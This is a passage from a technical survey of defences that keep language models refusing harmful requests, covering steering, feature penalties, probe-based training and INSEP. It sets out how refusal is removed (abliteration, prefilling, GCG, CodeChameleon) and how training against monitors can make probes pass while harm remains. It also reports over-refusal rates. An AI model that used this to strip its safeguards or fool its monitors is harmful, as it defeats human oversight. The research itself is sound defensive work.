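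### Preventative steering and emergent misalignment

Emergent misalignment is the spread of bad behaviour from a narrow fine-tuning task to unrelated questions. For example, Betley and colleagues (2025) found that a model fine-tuned to write insecure code could suggest self-harm in answer to an everyday question. *Persona Vectors*, a 2025 paper by Chen, Arditi and others, proposed preventative steering as a way to stop unwanted traits from developing during fine-tuning. (This is a different Chen from the one behind *Target-free Latent Safety Alignment*.)

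Kaczér and colleagues tested the method independently. They computed an "evil" vector by having a model answer the same questions under an evil system prompt and a helpful one. They kept the answers a judge found suitably evil or good, averaged the activations over the answer tokens, and subtracted the helpful average from the evil one. During fine-tuning, they added five times this vector to the residual stream at one layer.

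They fine-tuned two Qwen2.5 models on each of four datasets of subtly harmful answers, with 5,400 examples per run. They then asked 24 variants of open-ended questions unrelated to the training data, plus 30 held-out questions from the training domain. The table gives the share of answers that a judge found misaligned but coherent:

| Model and data | General, ordinary training | General, steered training | In domain, ordinary training | In domain, steered training |
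|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, code | 4.0% | 0.1% | 51.6% | 51.3% |
| 7B, legal | 25.3% | 1.0% | 22.7% | 3.9% |
| 7B, medical | 19.8% | 0.2% | 51.7% | 29.7% |
| 7B, security | 26.3% | 1.8% | 16.8% | 6.2% |
| 32B, code | 4.2% | 0.0% | 56.7% | 46.3% |
| 32B, legal | 40.8% | 0.6% | 31.3% | 0.9% |
| 32B, medical | 35.4% | 0.4% | 64.3% | 3.2% |
| 32B, security | 40.8% | 1.2% | 25.3% | 2.1% |

Steering nearly eliminated misalignment on general questions without making the models produce gibberish. On the legal data, the 7B model's share of incoherent answers to these questions fell from 22.7% to 5.7%. Each figure comes from a single run, but the pattern holds for every dataset and both model sizes.

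The steered models also learned much less of the narrow behaviour in the data, except on code. Bad medical advice may itself be an expression of malice, in which case the vector already produces much of the behaviour and training has little reason to change the weights. An evil persona alone probably does not teach a model to write subtle security flaws, which would explain the exception for code. The method therefore does not cleanly separate a trait from a task that depends on it, though a developer might welcome the loss of bad medical advice.

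Steering did not impair learning on harmless supervised tasks. In one task, Kaczér and colleagues swapped the meanings of arithmetic operators. With the hardest set of swaps, the steered model scored 39.2%, compared with 37.7% after ordinary fine-tuning. A penalty for departing from the original model's predictions kept the score at zero.

Reinforcement learning gave a very different result. Kaczér and colleagues trained a 3B model on school mathematics problems with GRPO, which samples several answers to each problem and reinforces those that score best. Accuracy rose from 66.3% to 90.7% without steering, but ended at 66.0% with a steering strength of 1 and at 38.3% with a strength of 5. This is probably because the model learns from answers it writes itself, and steering with the evil vector mainly makes those answers worse without helping it solve the problems.

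A method that uses no vector did nearly as well against emergent misalignment. Kaczér and colleagues mixed 5% ordinary helpful answers into the training data, choosing answers to which misaligned models assigned much lower probability than an aligned model did. This reduced general misalignment in the 7B model by 94.3% on average, compared with 96.6% for steering, and preserved the narrow behaviour. The model's answers were less coherent than with steering but more coherent than after ordinary fine-tuning.

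These experiments concern bad training data. None includes an attacker who sends jailbreaks or edits activations, so they give no evidence that preventative steering makes refusals robust.

### Keeping a concept out of fine-tuning

Casademunt and colleagues (2025) proposed concept ablation in *Steering Out-of-Distribution Generalization with Concept Ablation Fine-Tuning*. It applies the same operation as refusal ablation to a concept that the trainer does not want the model to use.

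Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *BLOCK-EM*, pursue a similar goal with a penalty. They leave the concept in the activations and charge the model for strengthening it. Their concepts are sparse autoencoder features at layer 20 of Llama-3.1-8B, chosen in three stages:

1. They fine-tune a copy of the model on bad financial advice until it becomes broadly misaligned. They keep the 250 features whose average activation rises most and the 250 whose activation falls most.
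2. They steer with each feature separately. A useful feature should make the original model misaligned when pushed one way and repair the misaligned copy when pushed the other way.
3. They tune the strength for each remaining feature, allowing at most 10% incoherent answers, and select the 20 features with the strongest effects.

They then fine-tune the original model again. For a feature associated with misalignment, the penalty is $\max(0,\, z - z_{\text{base}})^2$, where $z$ is its activation in the model being trained and $z_{\text{base}}$ its activation in the frozen original. A feature that rises from 2 to 5 incurs a penalty of 9, and one that falls from 2 to 1 incurs no penalty. For features that fall during misalignment, the penalty is $\max(0,\, z_{\text{base}} - z)^2$.

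On financial advice, a strong penalty reduced general misalignment from 40% to 2.8%, but 12% of answers became incoherent. A weaker penalty had a better trade-off. Across six datasets, including code and health advice, penalising the features found on financial advice reduced misalignment by an average of 93% and increased incoherence by an average of 2.7 percentage points. Penalising 20 random features did not help, and choosing features only by how much their activations changed helped only partly. Causal tests were therefore important for choosing features, as they are for choosing a refusal direction. Ustaomeroglu and Qu also found that the penalty reduced misalignment more than preventative steering did at a similar level of performance on the narrow task.

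With more epochs of training, misalignment gradually returned even under strong penalties. Freezing all the layers after the penalised one did not prevent this. Another search found new features at layer 20 that could steer misalignment, and penalising the old and new features together kept the misalignment rate lower. The model had apparently learned to produce the same behaviour through different features, much as refusal moved to new directions in Coalson and Hong's experiments. Concept ablation may have the same weakness, because it removes the reward for using the chosen concept while training still pushes the model to fit the bad answers.

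### Sparse autoencoder features as adversary targets

An adversary could push such features towards harmful values while the model trains to refuse. Ustaomeroglu and Qu do not do this, since their penalty only limits how far the features may move. Other work steers features in models that have already been trained, which shows what such an adversary might target.

In *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators*, Assogba, Cortellazzi and colleagues (2026) look for features that jailbreaks change. They compare a harmful request on its own with the same request inside a jailbreak template, using only the tokens that appear in both. They keep the features that shift consistently across 2,020 such pairs, and push them back towards their values on the plain request whenever the model runs.

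They learned the shifts from five template attacks but also tested seven others, including six that reword the request. In all four models, steering selected features balanced safety and usefulness better on these unfamiliar attacks than steering with an ordinary difference in means. LAT reached higher peak safety in three of the models. In Llama-3.1-8B the two were about equally safe, but LAT damaged general ability more. LAT also had about twice as much training data, so the comparison is only approximate.

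An adversary could imitate the internal effect of a jailbreak by reversing the sign of these shifts. However, Assogba and colleagues show that a fixed choice of features and strengths is equivalent to adding a single vector to the activations, so training against this adversary would be ordinary steering with a better-chosen vector. Using a different subset of features at each training step would expose the model to more kinds of failure, and the dictionary would make such subsets easy to construct.

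Choosing the subset could be difficult. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) reports that suppressing the features that best induced misalignment in Qwen and Gemma 2 did not repair misaligned models, but strengthening a safety-related feature often did. In a Llama model fine-tuned on bad medical advice, amplifying a feature for claims about being an assistant lowered misalignment from 22.9% to 1.7%. An adversary that only amplifies harmful features might therefore miss failures caused by the loss of protective ones.

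None of these three experiments trains a model to refuse while an adversary steers its features. They therefore don't show whether such training would protect against real jailbreaks, or whether the model would learn to bypass the chosen features as it did under the penalty.

### Several harmful behaviours from one search

Chen and colleagues train models to refuse even when steered towards harm. They object that earlier adversaries mostly produce direct compliance, and their target-free method is meant to address this. LAT has the same limitation if its harmful target answers all comply directly. It also produces only one perturbation per prompt at each step.

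The target-free adversary prescribes no answer. It optimises $K$ vectors $v_1, \dots, v_K$ of length 1, in three steps:

1. It adds each vector, scaled to a strength $\lambda$, at every token position in layer 10 and measures how the activations at layer 20 change.
2. It averages the change caused by $v_k$ over a batch of harmful prompts. The result, $c_k$, is long only if the vector has a large and similar effect on different prompts. Changes of $(4, 0)$ and $(-4, 0)$ average to zero.
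3. It places the averages side by side in a matrix $C$ and adjusts the vectors to increase the nuclear norm of $C$, which is the sum of its singular values.

The nuclear norm is larger when the effects are both large and different from one another. If two vectors each cause an average change of $(4, 0)$, the singular values are 5.66 and 0, for a total of 5.66. If the changes are $(4, 0)$ and $(0, 4)$, the singular values are 4 and 4, for a total of 8. The adversary therefore scores higher by finding a second effect than by repeating the first.

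After ten such steps, the trainer fixes the vectors and fine-tunes the model to refuse harmful prompts under all of them. Another loss term keeps the model's predictions on harmless prompts close to those of the original model. The adversary then starts again from random vectors. In Chen and colleagues' timings, finding 64 vectors takes about 0.8 seconds, roughly as long as finding one with LAT, but memory use grows with the number of vectors.

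These interventions are optimised rather than taken from a labelled concept, and the objective includes no term for harm. The method assumes that a large, consistent change on prompts the model normally refuses will tend to stop the refusal. Chen and colleagues looked at the outputs afterwards and described some vectors as producing code, role-play or multilingual answers. By the definitions used here, the method is a gradient-based latent adversary, so its success is not evidence that attacking a known mechanism helps.

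A ten-step trace with 64 vectors partly supports the assumption. The share of harmful outputs rose from 17% with random vectors to 72% after two steps and was 67% at the end. To measure variety, Chen and colleagues grouped the harmful answers to each prompt by meaning and computed the entropy of the groups, which rose from 0.07 to 0.70. Two equally common groups would have an entropy of $\log 2 \approx 0.69$, so the variety for a typical prompt was modest for 64 vectors.

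The trained models were nevertheless more robust than those trained with LAT or ReFAT. The attack scores below come from StrongREJECT, an automated judge, with 100 being the most harmful. The averages are calculated from the published results and cover seven attacks, including CodeChameleon, which disguises requests as coding tasks. The last row for each model gives the refusal rate on harmless OR-Bench prompts.

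| Model | Measure | Original | LAT | ReFAT | Target-free |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Average attack score | 29.4 | 10.2 | 8.9 | 4.1 |
| | CodeChameleon | 23.3 | 19.9 | 18.9 | 6.3 |
| | Over-refusal | 5.6% | 21.5% | 16.7% | 12.5% |
| Llama-3-8B | Average attack score | 15.7 | 6.6 | 7.2 | 4.2 |
| | CodeChameleon | 22.3 | 19.2 | 18.7 | 8.3 |
| | Over-refusal | 10.0% | 38.4% | 29.9% | 19.5% |
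| Mistral-7B | Average attack score | 50.8 | 12.7 | 12.1 | 5.3 |
| | CodeChameleon | 25.9 | 22.8 | 22.3 | 8.9 |
| | Over-refusal | 1.2% | 4.7% | 3.6% | 4.2% |

The difference is clearest on CodeChameleon. LAT and ReFAT barely reduced this attack's score, while target-free training reduced it by well over half in all three models. In Llama, this attack accounts for about half of the total advantage over ReFAT. These results fit the claim that the older adversaries never exposed the model to harmful answers written as code. The multilingual attack fits the claim less well, since LAT and ReFAT already reduced its score substantially.

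Chen and colleagues also tested whether variety causes the improvement. On Qwen, training with the 64 most dissimilar vectors from a set of 512 worked as well as training with all 512, and both worked better than training with one LAT direction. They conclude that variety matters more than number. But they did not test 64 similar vectors, so the experiment cannot separate the benefit of variety from the benefit of using 64 vectors instead of one.

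Over-refusal increased in every model. As printed, both training terms steer the activations, so the model is never trained in the unsteered state in which people will use it. Some of the extra refusals could come from the model compensating for steering that is absent in normal use. The training data also included 1,000 borderline prompts from OR-Bench, so over-refusal may be higher on other prompt collections.

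### Choosing a layer and a strength

Chen and colleagues steer at layer 10 because earlier work suggests that early layers mostly represent meaning and later ones determine how the model responds. They use the same pair of layers in all three models and do not report a comparison with other layers.

For preventative steering, researchers usually choose the layer where the vector changes a finished model's answers most. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) does this and uses layer 20 of 28 in Qwen2.5-7B. *Shifting the Gradient* (2026) uses the same layer in that model and the same relative depth in others. Reusing a relative depth is risky if the best layer for a trait varies widely between model families, as it did for refusal.

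The choice of layer also determines which weights can adapt. When Ustaomeroglu and Qu trained the whole model, layers after the penalised one could partly undo the penalty's effect. Freezing those layers reduced misalignment from 38% to 3% with hardly any extra incoherence. Adding a steering vector creates a different problem, because the layers before the steered one can learn to subtract the vector. A trainer could freeze those earlier layers so that the model has to learn to refuse with the vector present.

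Strengths are hard to compare between papers because the units differ. Chen and colleagues use $\lambda = 15$ for Qwen but 1.5 for Llama and Mistral, perhaps because typical activations differ in length. Ustaomeroglu and Qu express strength as a fraction of the median activation length, which is about 14.9 at their layer, so a strength of 0.7 adds a vector of length 10.4. Kaczér and colleagues use a strength of 5, which multiplies the whole difference between evil and helpful answers and so moves the activations far beyond the average evil answer.

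Kaczér and colleagues tried steering strengths from 1 to 5 and found that lower values left more misalignment and sometimes made answers much less coherent.

On Qwen, the target-free adversary became more effective as $\lambda$ rose from 5 to 15. Above 15, its outputs grew more varied but less harmful, which suggests that the push had begun to disrupt the model instead of redirecting it. Models trained against these stronger pushes were slightly less robust, refused more harmless requests and gave less useful answers in AlpacaEval, a test of everyday instructions.

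Knowledge tests can miss this kind of damage. When Assogba and colleagues steered finished models more strongly, the models became worse at following precise instructions, roughly in proportion to the gain in safety, but their MMLU scores hardly changed.

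## Training against probes and separable activations

When a trainer ablates or steers activations, the loss still depends only on the model's answers. A probe can help by locating a direction for the adversary to attack. A trainer can also include the probe's score in the loss. Training then acts directly on the activations to lower the score, which does not necessarily make the answers safer.

### Probes that locate a target

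*NeuroBreak* (2025) fits a linear probe for harmfulness at every layer, using 3,600 examples for training and 400 for validation. Accuracy rises from 76% in the early layers to a peak of 93% in later ones. A trainer could ablate the probe's weight vector $w$, or steer along it, and train the model to refuse anyway.

An accurate probe's direction $w$ can still be a poor target. *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* (2026) measures probes by AUROC, the probability that a probe scores a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one (0.5 is chance). Probes on three base models without safety training reached 0.907–0.944, compared with 0.946–0.976 for the safety-trained versions. A classifier given only each prompt's word counts reached 0.834–0.846. Much of what these probes detect is therefore present before safety training, and some of it is vocabulary. An adversary that attacks such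 a direction might remove information about the topic without disturbing refusal, so the direction needs the same causal tests as a difference-in-means direction.

*Learning to Stay Safe* (2026) uses a harmfulness predictor in training without making its score a training target. The score sets the balance between learning from new data and staying close to a frozen reference model. Because the predictor uses the reference model's activations, the model being trained cannot lower the score by changing its own.

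### How a score can fall while behaviour stays the same

Suppose the probe's score is $z(h) = w^\top h + b$, with positive values meaning harmful. A common loss is $\max(0,\, 1 + z)$, which is zero once the score is −1 or lower.

For example, a probe might compute the score $z(h) = h_1 - 3$, where the first coordinate $h_1$ is 5 on harmful answers and 1 on harmless ones. The scores are 2 and −2, and the losses are 3 and 0. If training subtracts 3 from $h_1$ everywhere, the scores become −1 and −5 and both losses are zero, but the two kinds of answer still differ by 4 in $h_1$. Later layers can adjust to the constant shift and produce the same text as before.

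Refitting the probe removes this shortcut. The new boundary lies midway between the shifted groups, at $h_1 = 0$, so the harmful answers score 2 again and the loss returns to 3. To lower the loss permanently, the model has to make the activations on its own answers resemble those on harmless text. It can do this by writing harmless text, but it could also change the activations while still writing harmful text. More generally, training against a monitor risks producing a model that passes the monitor but still behaves harmfully.

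### Fine-tuning with a probe that keeps up

Researchers in Zurich and Tübingen compared frozen and refitted probes in *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026). They started from models that comply with harmful requests. One was Mistral 7B Instruct v0.1, which lacks safety training. The other was Llama 3 8B Instruct after Heretic, an automated abliteration tool, had removed its refusals. Training proceeds as follows:

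1. The trainer fits a probe at layer 19 to 750 harmful and 750 harmless answers from BeaverTails, a public dataset. Every token of an answer gets that answer's label.
2. The current model writes answers to eight harmful and eight harmless prompts.
3. The trainer scores each token of these answers and updates the model to lower the loss below.
4. It refits the probe on the original labelled answers, using the updated model's activations, and returns to step 2. A run lasts up to 50 updates.

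$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{T}|}\sum_{t \in \mathcal{T}}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\max\big(0,\, 1 + z_k(h_t)\big) + \beta\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{KL}}$$

Here $\mathcal{T}$ is the set of answer tokens and $K$ is the number of probes. The KL term keeps the model's predictions on ordinary instructions close to those of the original model.

The simplest version has one linear probe. The main alternative transforms each activation $h$ into $\mathrm{ReLU}(Eh + e)$, where ReLU sets negative values to zero, and applies 16 linear probes to the result. A token counts as harmful if any of the 16 scores is positive. The region where no score is positive is a polytope, a shape with flat sides, in the transformed space, but its boundary can bend in the original activation space. Refitting updates the 16 probes but leaves the transformation fixed.

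With frozen probes, the probe loss fell to zero, but the average StrongREJECT score (here on a scale from 0 to 1) stayed above 0.40. The activations for harmful and harmless text had moved across the boundary together, much as in the example above. Refitted probes reduced harm far more. The table gives scores on 40 requests from ClearHarm, a set of unambiguously harmful requests. It also includes direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model to prefer a harmless answer over a harmful one to the same prompt.

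| Model | Training | Direct request | GCG | Prefilling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | None | 0.73 | 0.52 | 0.77 |
| | DPO, 750 pairs | 0.15 | 0.46 | 0.66 |
| | Frozen linear probe | 0.61 | 0.37 | 0.60 |
| | Updated linear probe | 0.06 | 0.01 | 0.03 |
| | Updated polytope | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Abliterated Llama 3 8B | None | 0.76 | 0.34 | 0.72 |
| | DPO, 750 pairs | 0.52 | 0.03 | 0.73 |
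| | Frozen linear probe | 0.53 | 0.32 | 0.41 |
| | Updated linear probe | 0.22 | 0.13 | 0.14 |
| | Updated polytope | 0.05 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Standard Llama 3 8B | Its original safety training | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.59 |

The prefilling results stand out because the training data contained no prefilled answers. Models trained with ablation alone usually gained little protection against prefilling. The probe loss probably explains the difference, since it covers up to 256 tokens of the model's own answers. Early in training, many of these answers comply with the request, so the model learns to change course partway through a harmful answer.

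The GCG results are weaker evidence because the attack was ineffective even without a defence. Both untrained models were less harmful under GCG than when asked directly.

The polytope scored better than the linear probe here, but on Mistral the trade-off between safety and usefulness hardly changed as $K$ varied from 1 to 64. Refitting seems to matter much more than the number of probes.

### Safe answers without refusals

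The loss contains no examples of good answers to harmful requests, and the trained models seldom refused such requests. Explicit refusals made up at most 1% of responses from the selected models with updated probes. When asked for a tutorial on making a bomb, the Llama model said that a "bomb" is an especially tasty dish and gave a recipe for chicken fajitas. Other responses looked compliant but contained only placeholders. A large share of responses, particularly from Mistral, broke down into repetition or fragments.

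The judge gave all of these a low harm score, although a garbled answer is worse than a refusal. The models still answered most harmless requests, with over-refusal on XSTest at or below 6%. Average scores on tests of knowledge, mathematics and instruction-following stayed within 5% of the original because the researchers selected only checkpoints that met this condition.

Training against dishonesty probes did not cause the same breakdown, and Qwen3-14B's answers remained coherent. On 100 prompts from MASK, which tests whether a model contradicts its own beliefs under pressure, its honesty rose from 47% to 63% with a linear probe and to 70% with the polytope.

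The researchers then ran Heretic on the safety-trained models. It raised the harm score of the standard Llama model from 0.09 to 0.76, but changed the scores of the models with updated probes by only −0.03 to +0.07. Models trained with a probe fitted from scratch at every step were less resistant, and the scores of three of the four rose by 0.18–0.22.

This test may overstate the protection. Heretic searches for the edit that leaves the fewest refusals. These models barely refuse, so counting refusals does little to guide the search towards an edit that restores harmful answers. In the Llama model, abliteration had also removed the usual refusal direction before probe training began. The paper says that its jailbreak attacks were not adapted to the defence and cannot establish that the models are secure.

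The scores are also uncertain. For the Llama model with an updated linear probe, the paper reports 0.22 on direct requests in one table and 0.35 in another, with the same checkpoint and prompts.

Further fine-tuning on 400 harmless conversations raised the polytope-trained Llama's harm score from 0.09 to 0.83, while the standard Llama's rose only from 0.11 to 0.12. The researchers suggest that the new training overrides the small update that had made the abliterated model safe, but they did not test this.

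### Can a fresh probe still read harmfulness?

To test whether monitoring would still work, the researchers fitted new linear probes to the trained models. The harmfulness probes had an AUROC of 0.85–0.90 on held-out examples, compared with 0.88 for the original Mistral and 0.89 for the abliterated Llama. In *Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity*, Wehner and Fritz (2025) similarly found that fitting new probes after training against toxicity probes recovered high detection accuracy. They also found that training against several probes at once brought little further benefit.

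These results show that models still represent harmful text differently from harmless text, but they are weaker evidence that a probe would catch a trained model behaving badly. The main test used answers from a dataset rather than the model's own, and a probe can tell the harmful answers from the harmless ones partly by their vocabulary. In one harmless recipe written by the trained Llama model, a fresh probe gave its highest scores to the word "bomb". AUROC was about as high after training with frozen linear probes, even though that training left the models harmful, so a high AUROC is little evidence that the training worked.

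### INSEP's separability score

Brugere and colleagues also train on activations, but they aim to stop abliteration. INSEP makes the activations on harmful and harmless prompts overlap along the refusal direction, so the difference in means is of little use to an attacker. ReFAT and DeepRefusal leave that difference in place and train the model to refuse even when the refusal direction is removed.

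INSEP reads the activation at the prompt's last token. For a batch of harmful prompts $U$ and a batch of harmless prompts $S$, it computes the difference-in-means direction $\hat r$ and projects each activation onto it, giving $p = \hat r^\top h$. The separability score is the squared gap between the two averages divided by the sum of the variances:

$$d = \frac{\big(\mathbb{E}_U[p] - \mathbb{E}_S[p]\big)^2}{\mathrm{Var}_U[p] + \mathrm{Var}_S[p]}$$

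Here is the score for three prompts of each kind, before and after training:

| | Harmful | Harmless | Gap | Sum of variances | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 4, 5, 6 | 0, 1, 2 | 4 | 2/3 + 2/3 = 4/3 | 16 ÷ 4/3 = 12 |
| After | 1, 3, 5 | 0, 2, 4 | 1 | 8/3 + 8/3 = 16/3 | 1 ÷ 16/3 ≈ 0.19 |

The score falls because the averages move closer together and the values within each group spread out. Shrinking all the activations would not lower the score. If every number in the first row were halved, the squared gap and the variances would both shrink to a quarter, and the score would still be 12.

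Both changes occurred in a real model, Llama-3.2-1B. At layer 8, 150 training steps reduced the average gap from 2.13 to 0.09 and increased the spread (the standard deviation within each group) from 0.39 to 1.33.

### An adversary that selects prompts

INSEP's adversary chooses which prompts the model trains on and leaves the activations alone. Each step works as follows:

1. The adversary draws 128 harmful and 128 harmless prompts.
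2. It rescales the activation space to even out the spread in different directions, an operation called whitening. It then finds the axis along which the harmful prompts lie furthest from the harmless average.
3. It projects all the prompts onto this axis and selects the 64 of each kind that give the highest separability score.
4. The trainer recomputes $\hat r$ on the selected prompts and lowers their score at the layer where it is highest, while preserving the model's normal behaviour.

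Checking every possible selection in step 3 is infeasible because there are about $10^{37}$ subsets of 64 prompts for each kind. Brugere and colleagues argue that the best subset is always a run of consecutive prompts when the prompts are sorted along the axis. Each kind has 65 such runs, which leaves $65^2 = 4{,}225$ pairs to check.

Lowering the score alone could make the model treat all prompts alike. Three further terms in the loss guard against this:

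$$\mathcal{L} = 4\,\frac{d}{d_0} + 4\,\mathcal{R} + 2\,\mathcal{C} + 2\,\mathcal{P}$$

$d_0$ is the separability before training. $\mathcal{R}$ is the loss on the original model's refusals of harmful prompts, and $\mathcal{C}$ is the loss on its helpful answers to harmless ones. $\mathcal{P}$ trains the model to refuse after a compliant opening drawn at random from 86 phrases. Brugere and colleagues discard harmful prompts that the original model answered and harmless ones that it refused, so training does not reinforce those mistakes.

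They tested each part by retraining Qwen2.5-7B without it. Harm scores again run from 0 to 1:

| Training | Harm under difference-in-means ablation | Harm under prefilling | Coherent answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 0.801 | 0.101 | 99.0% |
| Full INSEP | 0.052 | 0.022 | 100.0% |
| Random prompts and layers | 0.110 | 0.027 | 99.3% |
| No separability term | 0.381 | 0.010 | 99.6% |
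| No refusal term | 0.263 | 0.008 | 99.1% |
| No prefilling term | 0.270 | 0.062 | 99.6% |
| No term for helpful answers | 0.030 | 0.010 | 58.7% |

The separability term accounts for much of the reduction in harm under ablation, but the behavioural terms alone cut harm by more than half. The adversary adds less. Choosing prompts and layers at random still held harm to 0.110, so most of the protection comes from lowering separability, however the prompts and layers are chosen. Without the term for helpful answers, the model produced even less harm because many of its answers were incoherent.

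### What INSEP leaves for a monitor

A linear probe can still tell harmful prompts from harmless ones when separability along $\hat r$ is low. For instance, the activations after training in the example could have a second coordinate, with the harmful prompts at $(1, 0)$, $(3, 2)$ and $(5, 4)$ and the harmless ones at $(0, 0)$, $(2, 2)$ and $(4, 4)$. The averages are $(3, 2)$ and $(2, 2)$, so the difference in means is still $(1, 0)$ and the score is still 0.19. But the first coordinate minus the second is 1 for every harmful prompt and 0 for every harmless one, so a linear probe that uses both coordinates separates them perfectly.

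INSEP had a similar effect on Llama-3.2-1B. At layer 8, AUROC along the difference in means fell from 0.997 to 0.488, which is no better than guessing. Along a direction that takes the spread into account, AUROC fell only from 1.000 to 0.999. An operator who monitors requests by their component along the refusal direction would therefore no longer be able to tell harmful from harmless prompts, but could still do so by fitting a new probe.

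An attacker could fit the same probe, but deleting its direction from the INSEP models did not restore harmful answers. Their harm scores under this attack averaged 0.036, while the original model's score rose from 0.08 to 0.40. Brugere and colleagues also found that the direction separates prompts at the first layer of the original model, before any processing related to refusal. They conclude that it tracks what a prompt is about rather than the decision to refuse.

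The two-coordinate example also shows a limit of the defence, because deleting the first coordinate would make the two groups identical. In general, removing the exact difference in means makes the groups' averages equal, so no linear probe can completely separate them at that layer. INSEP's protection must therefore depend on something else, such as errors in the attacker's estimate of that difference, nonlinear differences, or information at other layers and positions. Estimation error plausibly contributes, since refusal directions computed from separate sets of prompts had an average cosine similarity of 0.99 in the original model and about 0.8 after INSEP.

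These measurements suggest further drawbacks for monitoring, although Brugere and colleagues did not test for them. The distance between the group averages, relative to the spread in each direction, fell from 18.6 to 4.7 during normal training and to 2.7 when training ran six times as long. AUROC barely reflects this drop because it depends only on the order of the scores. A monitor with a smaller margin would probably need more labelled examples and make more mistakes on unfamiliar prompts. The near-perfect AUROC comes from prompts like those used in INSEP's training, so it is an optimistic guide to real use.

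The surviving probe's signal may also be less useful. If the probe detects only the topic of a request, a separate text classifier could do much the same job. An operator could not learn from such a probe whether the model itself is treating the request as harmful, which is what they would most need to know when a jailbreak disguises the request.

Brugere and colleagues suggest reducing separability along several axes at once, but have not tested it. Lower separability would leave less for attackers and linear monitors to use. Training could not remove every difference, because a model that refuses harmful prompts and answers harmless ones must represent the distinction somewhere. It might instead push the distinction into nonlinear patterns that simple probes would miss and current abliteration methods could not delete.

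## Testing a defended model against fresh direction estimates

An attacker who downloads a defended model can compute a new refusal direction from it. A tester who ablates only the old direction, computed before the defensive training, does not test this attack. The defence may then look robust when the training has only moved refusal to a different direction.

In the earlier two-dimensional example, harmful prompts average $(5, 2)$ and harmless ones $(1, 2)$, so ablating $(1, 0)$ makes the averages equal. Suppose training moves the averages to $(2, 6)$ and $(1, 2)$. Ablating $(1, 0)$ now gives $(0, 6)$ and $(0, 2)$, which differ by 4. The new difference in means is $(1, 4)$, and ablating that direction makes the averages equal again.

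### Original and re-estimated directions

*Beyond Surface Alignment* includes results for both attacks on Llama-3-8B after training with DeepRefusal, where $p$ controls how often the trainer ablates the direction:

| $p$ | ASR, original direction | ASR, re-estimated direction |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 76.6% | 77.7% |
| 0.1 | 56.6% | 79.7% |
| 0.3 | 11.1% | 73.5% |
| 0.5 | 0.4% | 3.3% |
| 0.7 | 0.2% | 0.0% |
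| 1 | 0.2% | 0.0% |

At $p = 0.3$, an attack with the re-estimated direction works almost as often on DeepRefusal as on a model trained without ablation. A test with only the original direction would suggest that DeepRefusal had nearly solved the problem. The model had stopped relying on that direction but still relied on one that an attacker could easily find.

The recommended setting, $p = 0.5$, closes this gap on Llama-3-8B but not on Llama-2-7B, where ASR is 0.0% with the original direction and 36.9% with the re-estimated one. The gap on Llama-2-7B was even larger after plain refusal training (20.7% and 73.3%) and after training on harmful prefixes (16.3% and 80.6%). Neither method targets the refusal direction, so an old direction can lose its effect through fine-tuning alone. The paper has no re-estimated results for Mistral-7B, so DeepRefusal's 0.0% there shows only that an earlier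 direction no longer works.

The original direction can be more dangerous than the re-estimated one. Circuit breakers, also known as representation rerouting (RR), train a model to divert the internal states that lead to harmful answers. On Llama-3-8B with this defence, the attack success rate (ASR) was 48.0% when the original direction was ablated and 1.2% when the re-estimated one was. Perhaps the diverted states dominated the new difference in means, so that ablating it removed the diversion's side effects and left refusal intact. A tester should therefore try both directions and count the higher result.

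Attackers can use the original direction only if they have the original weights, in which case they may not need the defended model. Truong (2026), in *Abliteration Mitigation via Refusal Aliases*, makes this point about AMRA, a defence that edits the weights to disguise the refusal signal as small random vectors. Truong recommends applying AMRA before a model's first release. Truong tested each defended model with a newly extracted direction.

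### Varying the estimate

A single new estimate can also miss the direction that matters, because the difference in means depends on the prompts, layer and token position. Brugere and colleagues tested INSEP, which lowers separability at the prompt's last token, against attacks that could also use the four tokens before it. On Llama-3.2-1B, the worst harm score (again on a scale from 0 to 1) was 0.328, up from 0.146 in their main tests, which used only the last position. Training INSEP on all five positions lowered the score to 0.133 but took 500 steps instead of 150.

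Changing the prompts used to estimate the direction mattered less. When Brugere and colleagues used CatQA, a collection of harmful questions outside INSEP's training data, plain difference-in-means ablation produced a harm score of 0.033 on the defended model and 0.489 on the original. This result covers only one small model and one attack.

An attacker can also optimise a direction instead of averaging activations. *Beyond Surface Alignment* reports an ASR of at most 1.3% for DeepRefusal on Llama-3-8B under three alternative directions, two based on refusal cones and one on a linear classifier. The paper does not specify whether these directions came from the defended model. Coalson and Hong later tested DeepRefusal themselves, with one difference-in-means direction and one found by RDO, the gradient-based search:

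| Model | *Beyond Surface Alignment*, re-estimated | Coalson and Hong, difference in means | Coalson and Hong, RDO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 0.2% | 16.0% | 37.5% |
| Llama-2-7B | 36.9% | 1.0% | 2.5% |

The two groups disagree about which model DeepRefusal protects. If Coalson and Hong had reused the original directions, that could explain their low result on Llama-2-7B. It would not explain the 16.0% on Llama-3-8B, where the original direction had almost no effect in the earlier paper. The groups also used different test prompts, and perhaps different training runs. In the outside test, RDO more than doubled the ASR on Llama-3-8B and raised it from 0.0% to 22.0% on Gemma-2-2B. A low result with the difference-in-means direction therefore does not rule out a more effective one.

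The tester also has to check that the attack works on the undefended model. In Brugere and colleagues' main tests, plain ablation of the original Gemma-2-2B produced a harm score of only 0.121. Coalson and Hong ablated a difference-in-means direction in a model of the same name and got an ASR of 91.0%. Differences in prompts and judges probably don't account for this gap. The fixed token position might explain it, since the same attack on the original Llama-3.2-1B scored 0.453 at the last token and 0.763 one token earlier. When the basic attack is this weak, a low score on a defended model is little evidence that the defence had any effect.

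Training results vary from run to run. Over three training seeds on Qwen2.5-7B, the standard error of AMRA's overall score was 0.197, almost half its average of 0.416. According to Brugere and colleagues' survey of earlier evaluations, the papers that introduced ReFAT, DeepRefusal, ART, AMRA and extended refusals did not vary the training seed. Testers should also repeat the attack with different samples of prompts, because chance variation in the estimated direction can look like a difference between defences.

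### Low harm from a broken model

As with the probe-trained models, a low harm score can hide gibberish and evasions. Brugere and colleagues therefore also measure how often a model's answers are coherent, how often they address the question directly, and how often the model refuses harmless prompts from XSTest and OR-Bench. They combine these measures with the harm score and MMLU accuracy:

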